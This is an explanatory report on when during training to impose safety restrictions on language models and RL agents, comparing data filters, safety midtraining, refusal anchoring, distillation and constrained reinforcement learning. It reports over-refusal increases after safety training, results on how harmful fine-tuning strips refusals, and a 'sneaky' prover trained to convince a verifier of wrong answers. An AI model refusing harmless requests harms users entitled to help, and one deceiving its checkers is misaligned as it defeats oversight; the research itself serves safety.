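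The capability loss is larger than for most of the filters described above. The paper reports a loss of two to four points, but averaging the printed scores before rounding gives 4.6 for the model trained with documents throughout. Two-thirds of that came from 11-point drops on both ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The two late models lost only two points on ARC-Easy but fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU.

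MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck with individual questions can't explain a six-point drop. Differences between training runs might explain it, since the team did only one run of each kind. The best estimate from this experiment is a loss of two points for a late start and four or five for an early one, but the difference between them is uncertain.

Some of the unrestricted model's misaligned answers may reflect confusion about the questions rather than a tendency to misbehave. Before post-training, it gave misaligned answers 44.7% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. It was also the model most influenced by the order of the two options, and the team presented every question in both orders, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%.

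A restriction that begins late is far cheaper to revise, and a developer could test hundreds of late versions for the price of one early version. Each full run took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. At the same rate, training on another billion tokens would take about 36 processor-hours and cost less than $100, not counting the work of generating the documents.

### Teaching safety in midtraining

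*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started later still, with finished base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights and were trained on about 200 million tokens, starting from a pool of 185,000 prompts. By default, a quarter of the prompts were unsafe. For each prompt, the model wrote a plan that set out the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, then reasoned through the prompt and answered it. A larger model rejected poor attempts.

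The team used the same format for a mathematics problem and an attempt to steal a password so that the model would handle harmful requests with the reasoning it uses for everything else, instead of learning refusal as a separate habit.

For the 4-billion-weight model, the average attack success rate fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and the average score on general tasks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Most of that rise probably has little to do with safety, because the base model had not yet been fine-tuned to answer requests and most of the new examples taught it to do so.

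Results after fine-tuning give a fairer comparison. The team fine-tuned several versions of the same model on general tasks, with no safety examples. The table shows the results as percentages, and its last two rows use midtraining data from earlier projects.

| Midtraining data | Attack success rate | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuned on its own answers | 13.6 | 59.4 |
| None, fine-tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers | 29.1 | 67.8 |
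| Zhao and colleagues' data | 7.6 | 74.9 |
| SafeLM data | 17.3 | 74.6 |
| Tice and colleagues' documents | 14.5 | 73.3 |

The new data gave the lowest attack success rate at all three model sizes. Its safety benefit also persisted under reinforcement learning that rewarded only general tasks. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of that training lowered the 4-billion-weight model's final safety score by 1.4 points with safety midtraining and by 13.2 points without it.

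At this late stage, the SafeLM data gave much less durable protection. The 4-billion-weight model trained on it had an attack success rate of 7.7% when half of the fine-tuning examples were about safety and 17.3% when none were. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, the rate rose from 12.4% to 37.1%, about the same as for a model with no safety midtraining that was fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These results fit Maini and colleagues' finding that harm tags protected poorly when introduced late, but they don't test timing directly, because nobody has trained a Qwen3 model on the SafeLM data from the first step.

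Zhao and colleagues also compared using the same reasoning data for fine-tuning and for midtraining. With midtraining, the 4-billion-weight model had a lower attack success rate (7.5% versus 22.8%) and a higher general score (74.7% versus 68.9%). They conclude that the data is more effective in midtraining.

The first figure may be unusually poor, though, since the same base model had a rate of only 10.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 of its own answers, half of them about safety. Midtraining also differs from fine-tuning partly in its training settings. Here the model learned to predict the user's prompt as well as the answer, while fine-tuning often trains only on the answer. A developer might get some of the benefit by changing those settings during fine-tuning.

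### Protecting the model at the start of fine-tuning

The order of training also matters within fine-tuning. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured when fine-tuning on harmless data wears away a model's refusals. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests in a fairly consistent direction. At each layer of the network, researchers can estimate this refusal direction by subtracting one average from the other:

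r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Increasing a model's activity along r makes it refuse, and removing that activity makes it comply. When the team fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue, r drifted from its original direction. It drifted fastest during the first of ten passes through the data, probably because the models make their largest errors then and their weights change most.

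Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far the activity extends along the original r:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × penalty

They compared a moderate penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout fine-tuning with a strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) in the early passes only. The table gives the average attack success rate as a percentage.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Moderate throughout | Strong at the start |
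|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. Keeping a strong penalty on throughout fine-tuning improved safety further but reduced accuracy. Applying the penalty only at the start avoids this loss, but fine-tuning takes longer because the model learns little about the new task while the penalty is on. The developer also has to find the right number of early passes for each model.

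Adding 1,000 safety examples to the strong early penalty lowered the attack success rates on the three models to 12.9%, 9.2% and 17.6%. Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of harmless expressions. This measure is crude, but harmfulness ratings from a separate judge also favoured the early penalty on all three models.

### A rule for the start time

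A restriction on knowledge should usually begin at the first step of training, because knowledge that a developer suppresses only later tends to return. Personal details are a kind of knowledge too, which may be why Korbak and colleagues found an advantage in restricting them early.

There are two main exceptions. A company that keeps its weights private may be able to screen requests instead, and a developer that adds most of the dangerous text in midtraining can concentrate its filtering there.

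For a restriction on behaviour, it makes sense to begin in midtraining or just after it, then check whether the behaviour survives post-training. Starting earlier is worthwhile only if it doesn't. The new text should be added while the learning rate is still high, and post-training should also include safety examples. This advice is based on results from models of up to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may respond differently. The developer also has to check that the late change doesn't damage the trained model, as Korbak and colleagues' new tags temporarily did.

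One exception is a model whose answers the software steers with tags, because SafeBeam usually worked best when the model had seen the tags from the first step. Another is a model that other people will fine-tune without safety examples. Models trained with the SafeLM recipe from the first step stayed safe well under benign fine-tuning, but the recipe's data did poorly when Zhao and colleagues added it late. Their own midtraining data worked much better, so a developer in this position should try that kind of data before paying for a new pretraining run.

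A constraint on fine-tuning should be strong at the start and can then be relaxed. It protects the model's refusals only from accidental damage, and only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it. Anyone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals can leave the constraint out.

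## Restricting a model that is already trained

A developer that restricts a finished model has to change weights that unrestricted training has already shaped. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that earlier training can hinder later training, but this effect seems much weaker in language models. The larger danger for language models is that safety training damages abilities they already have. Recent methods have greatly reduced that damage.

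### The warm-start penalty

A warm start begins a training run from an already trained network instead of from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested warm starts on three collections of small images. They trained a network on a random half of the training images until it stopped improving, then trained it on all of them. For comparison, they trained a network from random weights on all the images. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on new images. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network.

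| Network | CIFAR-10, fresh | CIFAR-10, warm | CIFAR-100, fresh | CIFAR-100, warm | SVHN, fresh | SVHN, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Simple three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

The warm-started ResNet scored 3.6 points lower than the fresh one on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 points lower on CIFAR-100. It fitted the training images equally well, so the gap appeared only on new images. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause the gap, but it was smaller when the first round included a larger share of the images.

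Logistic regression was almost unharmed because its loss has a single lowest point, so training moves toward the same solution from any starting weights. A deep network has many solutions that fit the training images equally well, and Ash and Adams suggest that the first round may prevent later training from reaching the best of them.

Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as a fresh start, because the network had to abandon most of what it had learned. Ash and Adams found a quicker repair, which they call shrink and perturb. Before the second round, it changes every weight θ to

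θ_new = λ·θ_old + p

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. Setting λ to 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh start. Without the repair, unfamiliar images produce much larger gradients than familiar ones and dominate the training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the familiar images, which makes the two sets of gradients more balanced. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, training with a λ of 0.6 reached the same accuracy as fresh starts in much less time.

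### Long training and later learning

Early training on a different kind of data can also do harm. Ash and Adams describe an experiment by Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2018), who trained networks on blurred images and then on sharp ones. These networks never did as well as those trained only on sharp images. The researchers called the sensitive early stage a critical learning period, by analogy with human vision.

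A more gradual problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new material. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) report that Dohare and colleagues (2024) found this loss after long training on changing image tasks, and that it began earlier in smaller networks.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

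The two smallest models began to get worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh cycle, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed. Larger models kept their plasticity longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Models trained on all the languages mixed together also lost some plasticity, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes in the training data.

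Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage with later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower at following instructions and about 2% lower on several general tests.

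To find the cause, the team added equal amounts of random noise to the weights of small models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Safety training also changes the weights, so it might do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer.

Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight. The smaller model had trained on well over 2,000 per weight before it declined. If this ratio is what matters, larger models may also decline when trained for longer. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

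### Which order of training suffers

These findings could count against restricting a model early or late. Suppose a developer filters virology out of a model's training data and later trains the model on it for a vetted laboratory. That later training is a warm start, and because the filter removed a whole subject instead of random documents, the model may resemble the networks that began with blurred images. A developer that instead trains on everything and then restricts the model risks the damage that Springer and colleagues found.

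The penalty is probably smaller for language models than in the image experiments. Ash and Adams trained for hundreds of passes through a small dataset, until the networks made no mistakes on it. A language model usually sees each document about once and never fits its training text so closely.

They also found that a warm start often helped when the second dataset was small but could hurt as that dataset grew. Safety post-training uses less than 1% of a model's training text, and even the strict biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8%. Both changes are therefore small compared with the training that came before.

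Results from language models also suggest a small penalty. In experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, at least for the first several cycles. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the strictly filtered model caught up with its unrestricted baseline on biology after training on 92 million tokens of biology text.

There is still some room for improvement. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then on a wider mix. Between the two stages, they replaced each matrix of weights W with

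W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This is the closest matrix to W whose columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. It keeps much of what the network has learned while making it easier to train further. The method did better than continuing to train without it or resetting the weights in standard ways. It took less than 1% of the training time, so a developer that widens a filtered model could easily try it.

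### What safety post-training costs

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) notes that its developers reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks. Lin and colleagues later found that such training reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The best remedy they tested was averaging the model's weights from before and after training.

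Some much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning.

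*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 and also used STAR-1, a set of examples that reason about a safety policy. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both tested STAR-1 on R1-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Sun and colleagues also developed a reinforcement learning method.

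The table gives average capability scores and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, all as percentages. The studies used different tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Capability before | Capability after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
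| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 55.1 | 1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 55.1 | 17.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | R1-7B | STAR-1 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 0.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 47.9 | 1.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-7B | Their own method | 65.5 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 1.0 |

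DirectRefusal lowered the 32-billion-weight model's average on these tests below the 40.8% it had scored before it was trained to reason. But this is an extreme case. Two teams found that STAR-1 lowered R1-7B's score by about four points, even though their tests only partly overlapped.

The same examples lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only about 1,000 worked examples, so the skill may be easier to overwrite. Xie and colleagues also allowed only 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, which may have cut off some answers and made the scores less reliable.

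Capability tests also don't measure unnecessary refusals. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, STAR-1 lowered the average capability score of another model, Qwen3-8B, by only 2.4 points, but raised its score on an over-refusal test, where lower is better, from 1.6% to 44.8%. A company with ordinary customers would probably care more about the increase in refusals than the loss in capability.

### Reducing the loss

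Much of the damage seems to come from the wording of the safety examples. Before training, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the examples in its own words, then discarded rewrites that were too long or discussed the instructions. With DirectRefusal, this recovered about three-quarters of the lost capability, raising the average capability score from 18.5% to 48.7%, while the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss.

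They also found that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals. Yang and colleagues' results suggest why so few might be enough. While the reasoning models read a harmful request, their internal activity was somewhat like that of ordinary chat models, which tend to refuse. The activity linked to refusal then dropped sharply at the first word of the response, usually something like "Okay" or "Alright".

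When the team forced an 8-billion-parameter model to begin its responses with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the success rate of attacks fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. The model still had the ability to refuse, and training only had to bring it back into use.

Sun and colleagues instead tried to stop safety training from interfering with reasoning. At each step, they calculated the gradient for safety, g_s, and the gradient for reasoning, g_r. If the two pointed in conflicting directions, with a negative dot product, they replaced the safety gradient with

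g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²]·g_r

The gradient correction removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. The training data also included reasoning problems alongside the safety examples. R1-7B scored 93.1% on a set of 500 mathematics problems with the gradient correction and 90.6% without it.

Some capability was still lost in Sun and colleagues' tests, although they describe the loss as eliminated. R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and gains on the other tests made up for less than half of that loss. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The correction guarantees no conflict only for very small training steps, and real ones are larger.

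Refusals of harmless requests also increased. R1-7B refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 22.3% afterwards, even though the team had included examples meant to prevent this. Without those examples, it refused 47.7%.

### When safety and capability conflict

Young offers a geometric account of why some safety training reduces capability and some does not. It treats a model's internal activity as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in another makes it better at some task. Let α be the angle between the two directions, and B the largest movement that training allows. If the capability changes by C, the greatest possible safety gain, S, is

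S = C·cos α + sin α·√(B² − C²)

At 90°, safety and capability are independent, so the developer can get the full safety gain, B, with no change in capability. At 120°, the full safety gain lowers capability by half of B. If the developer instead holds capability constant, the safety gain is still sin 120° × B, or about 87% of the maximum.

Young describes an angle of 0° as an unavoidable trade-off, but at that angle the formula gives S = C, so safety and capability rise together. A conflict requires an angle above 90°. The paper's main measure, the tax rate, doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because for a single capability it equals cos² α, which is the same whether the cosine is positive or negative. A high tax rate means that safety and capability are closely linked, but not that one harms the other.

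Under this account, accidental overlap between unrelated capabilities should shrink as models grow, because two unrelated directions are less likely to overlap in a space with more dimensions. In a model with d dimensions, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate on average, so ten capabilities in a model with 4,096 dimensions would add about 0.24 percentage points. The overlap would not shrink if the number of separate capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions. Overlap that comes from the subjects themselves would also remain. Refusing a request for a weapon may overlap little with mathematics, but knowledge of dangerous viruses and knowledge of vaccines probably overlap in models of any size.

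Young shows that the theory fits several earlier results but does not count them as evidence for it, since other theories would fit them too. The formula also describes the best possible outcome for small changes, and actual training can do much worse. Xie and colleagues recovered most of one loss just by rewording the examples, so an unavoidable conflict can't have caused most of that loss.

### Limiting rare failures

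A good average safety score can hide a few serious failures. If fine-tuning leaves 95 safe answers unchanged and ruins five, the average may still look acceptable. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of failures directly, with a method called chance-constrained fine-tuning. It requires that

P(Δℓ ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Δℓ is the increase in loss on a safe answer since fine-tuning began, t is the largest acceptable increase, and ε is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. The main experiments set t to 0.1 and ε to 0.05, so for at least 95% of the examples, the probability of the safe answer may fall by no more than about 10%.

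A count of failures has no useful gradient, so the method uses an upper bound on the count, which does have one. At each step it checks whether the planned update would break the limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table shows results, as percentages, for models that the researchers were also training on school mathematics.

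| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, constrained | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion weights | 63.3 | 26.7 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 30.0 | 32.5 | 68.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 35.5 | 26.8 | 89.4 | 79.4 |

The smaller Qwen model's safety improved greatly, but its mathematics score fell by more than half. The constraint did not seem to lower the larger model's score, though scores varied by several points between runs. Losses were no more than about five points on two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and classifying news stories.

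The constraint keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, even if that behaviour is poor. Before the test, Entesari and Fazlyab gave each of the three models preliminary safety training, which made two of them worse. Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then held it near the higher figure. A developer should check that the starting model is safe before using such a constraint.

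### Borrowing safety from another model

The methods above add safety to each model separately. Shang and colleagues instead used one small safety-pretrained model, SafeLM, as a teacher for models with ordinary pretraining. The student continues a passage from SafeLM's safety data in its own words. At each token, the software compares the student's probabilities for the next token, p, with the teacher's, q, and trains the student to reduce

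Σ p(v)·log[p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over possible next tokens v, but in practice it includes only those to which the student assigns the highest probability. Because the student writes the text, the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes. The student also trains on ordinary instructions so it keeps its other abilities.

The main test measured how much safety remained after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table gives the average attack success rate, as a percentage, on four sets of harmful requests. Every model except SafeLM started from SmolLM2.

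| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on its own text | 0.16 | 5.16 | 5.00 |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on the teacher's text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 15.16 |
| Student of a teacher with only safety post-training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 14.04 |
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 11.58 |

Only the first student did better than a model with ordinary safety post-training, so the method needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and text written by the student. The first student also kept SmolLM2's general ability, which is far above SafeLM's mainly because SmolLM2 trained on much more text.

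The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B was 11.9% with distillation and 16.7% with ordinary safety post-training. For a model that handles images as well as text, the rates were 8.8% and 33.3%, even though the teacher had learned only from text.

Deliberate attacks removed most of the benefit. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary model. At 20% harmful examples, the student had no advantage over the ordinary model, while SafeLM complied with 23.2% of requests.

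Shang and colleagues also used O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model to teach a student model, Zephyr-7B, to behave as if it had never learned dangerous biology. After benign fine-tuning, the student's score on dangerous biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, the student's average on general tests was 5.5 points lower than the unlearned model's, and its mathematics score was 17.9%, compared with 32.5%. The fine-tuning used only mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the student's biology score would stay low if someone retrained it on biology.

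A company that keeps its weights private may not need to build safe behaviour into every model from the start, because it could use one safety-pretrained teacher to distill that behaviour into many student models. Training a model of SafeLM's size costs about $10,000, plus the work of preparing the data, or the company could use a published one for free.

There is less evidence for the largest models. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher for behaviour, and their largest student had 8 billion weights. A small teacher may also fail to detect harm in technical answers beyond its capability. For models with public weights, distillation is a poor substitute for early restriction, because an attacker can choose the fine-tuning data.

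### The cost of correcting a mistake

A restriction added to a trained model is much cheaper to revise than one imposed from the start. Huang and colleagues' safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, which would cost less than $4 at $2 per processor-hour. Olmo 3's largest model also has 32 billion weights, and repeating its whole training would take 56 days and cost $2.75 million.

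The practical difference is smaller than those figures suggest, because a developer that changes its safety examples also has to write and test the new ones, and may have to repeat any training that came after them. Repeating all nine days of Olmo 3's post-training would cost about $440,000, or a sixth of the price of a new model. Late training can also be a large job. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors for their 671-billion-weight model.

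How hard it is to correct an early restriction depends on the mistake. If a filter removed too much, the developer can often continue training on the missing text. Maiwald and colleagues restored viral knowledge to their filtered protein models with about $80 of computing time. This helps a developer that wants the knowledge back, but it makes the filter less secure. Repairing the damage to neighbouring subjects might take more text.

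If a filter removed too little, the model has already learned the dangerous material. The developer must then either suppress that knowledge, though further fine-tuning tends to undo the suppression, or pay for a new pretraining run. A developer that is unsure where to set a filter therefore has a reason to choose the stricter setting and keep the removed text for possible later use.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the advantage of being able to revise it easily. A company that runs the model on its own machines can replace an unsafe version for every user within days, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version however quickly the developer fixes it.

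## Restricting reinforcement learning from the start

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a restriction changes what it tries as well as what it learns. A developer can put the restriction in the reward from the first step, or reward success alone and restrict the model once it is competent. Restricting early may keep the model from discovering good strategies, because it can't learn that a strategy works without trying it. If the developer waits, the model may be left with bad habits and can make more harmful mistakes while it learns.

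### Maximising reward under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning is the standard way to define such a restriction. A policy, π, is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. J_r(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns in one attempt, and J_c(π) is the average total cost, where cost counts unsafe events. The developer chooses a limit, d, and looks for the policy that will

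maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Many methods use the Lagrangian form of this problem, which replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty, λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ·[J_c(π) − d]

While the number of unsafe events is above the limit, the training software raises λ, so unsafe events reduce the score more. When the number is below the limit, it lowers λ, and reward matters more. Suppose the limit is 25, and one policy earns a reward of 20 with 40 unsafe events while another earns 10 with 25. If λ is 0.2, the first policy scores 20 − 0.2 × (40 − 25) = 17 and the second scores 10. If λ rises to 1, the first policy scores only 5, while the second still scores 10.

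A developer could instead fix the penalty in advance. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against this because nobody can tell beforehand which value will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested constraints in Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's release announcement, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. In the simulated rooms, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The robot can be a simple one that slides and turns, a wheeled car, or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each attempt lasts 1,000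 steps, and the constrained algorithms had a limit of 25 unsafe steps per attempt.

The table gives averages over 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty, with three training runs for each. PPO and TRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms, and their Lagrangian versions apply the constraint from the first step. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is another way to enforce a limit. All figures are relative to ordinary PPO.

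| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost about 70% to 75% of the reward. CPO kept much more of the reward, but only by breaking the limit. The loss of reward was larger in rooms with more hazards, where Lagrangian PPO earned 13% of the ordinary reward, compared with 35% in the easier rooms.

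Some of this loss doesn't depend on when the constraint begins. If the quickest route to a goal runs through a hazard, any effective constraint will make the robot take a slower one. Doggo's results are harder to explain this way. Without a constraint, it learned to walk and did well at its tasks, but with one it earned almost no reward under either Lagrangian method. Walking isn't unsafe in itself, so the constraint probably interfered with learning to walk. A developer might avoid this by letting Doggo learn to walk in an empty room, then adding the hazards and the constraint. Ray and colleagues didn't test this, but they recommended research on moving a trained agent to a setting with different safety requirements.

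The main argument for an early constraint is in the last column of the table, where runs constrained from the start had about a quarter as many unsafe events during training as unconstrained runs. A developer that trains without the constraint and adds it afterwards may end up with an equally safe robot, but only after many more accidents. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves those accidents out.

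However, the constrained runs still had many accidents. A run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps, or 250,000 of the 10 million steps that the two simpler robots trained for. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms of this kind must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A developer training a physical robot near people would therefore need an additional safeguard.

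Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested Lagrangian methods with a limit of zero, and training became so unstable that the methods couldn't earn a reasonable reward.

### Introducing constraints gradually

A developer can also tighten the constraint in stages. Reordering the training text makes little difference to large models in pretraining, but a curriculum could matter more in reinforcement learning because it affects which situations the system encounters at all.

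*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2023) compared training under gradually tightened constraints with training under strict constraints throughout. The policies trained with gradual tightening earned more reward when deployed under the strict constraints. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) also tightens constraints gradually, and applies the method to language models by limiting how many tokens they use for reasoning. Looser early limits suit a simulator or a text-only task, where a violation does no damage.

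If violations during training do matter, the developer can keep the system safe by other means while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) describes an automatic teacher that steps in whenever the learner is about to break a constraint and moves it to a safe state. The paper compares this to training wheels, which prevent falls but hold a child back if they never come off. The teacher therefore chooses the sequence of interventions that gives the best performance at the end of training.

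Another approach is to begin with easier or less dangerous tasks. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, have the system gather knowledge that it can use later in more dangerous environments. But Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ordering tasks only to speed up learning can lead to violations during training and worse behaviour afterwards. Their method chooses tasks with safety in mind, and it achieved optimal performance with fewer violations during training than the other curricula they tested.

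The safety allowance can also follow a schedule. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tested one such method, Simmer, on Safety Gym tasks and found much lower cost rates than with a Lagrangian method. A gradual approach can therefore improve final reward or safety during training, and sometimes both. These results come mostly from small simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect in a large language model.

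### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

When a language model practises school mathematics, a bad attempt harms nobody, so an early restriction is worthwhile only if it improves the finished model. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a restriction requiring the model's solutions to be easy to check. Such solutions could matter for safety if people have to rely on systems that outperform them at the task.

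OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct answers, according to its paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The model's solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less optimised model.

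The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that included the prover's solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it had to convince the verifier of a correct solution, and in the sneaky role it had to convince the verifier of an incorrect one.

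In the main experiments, the prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. If V′ was positive, the reward was V′ when the answer suited the role and −V′ when it didn't. If V′ was zero or negative, the reward was −1. A correct solution that scored at or below the batch average therefore received a penalty even in the helpful role.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the model it started from. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. The legibility requirement thus doubled the share of wrong answers, from about 20% to 40%. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone,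 which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

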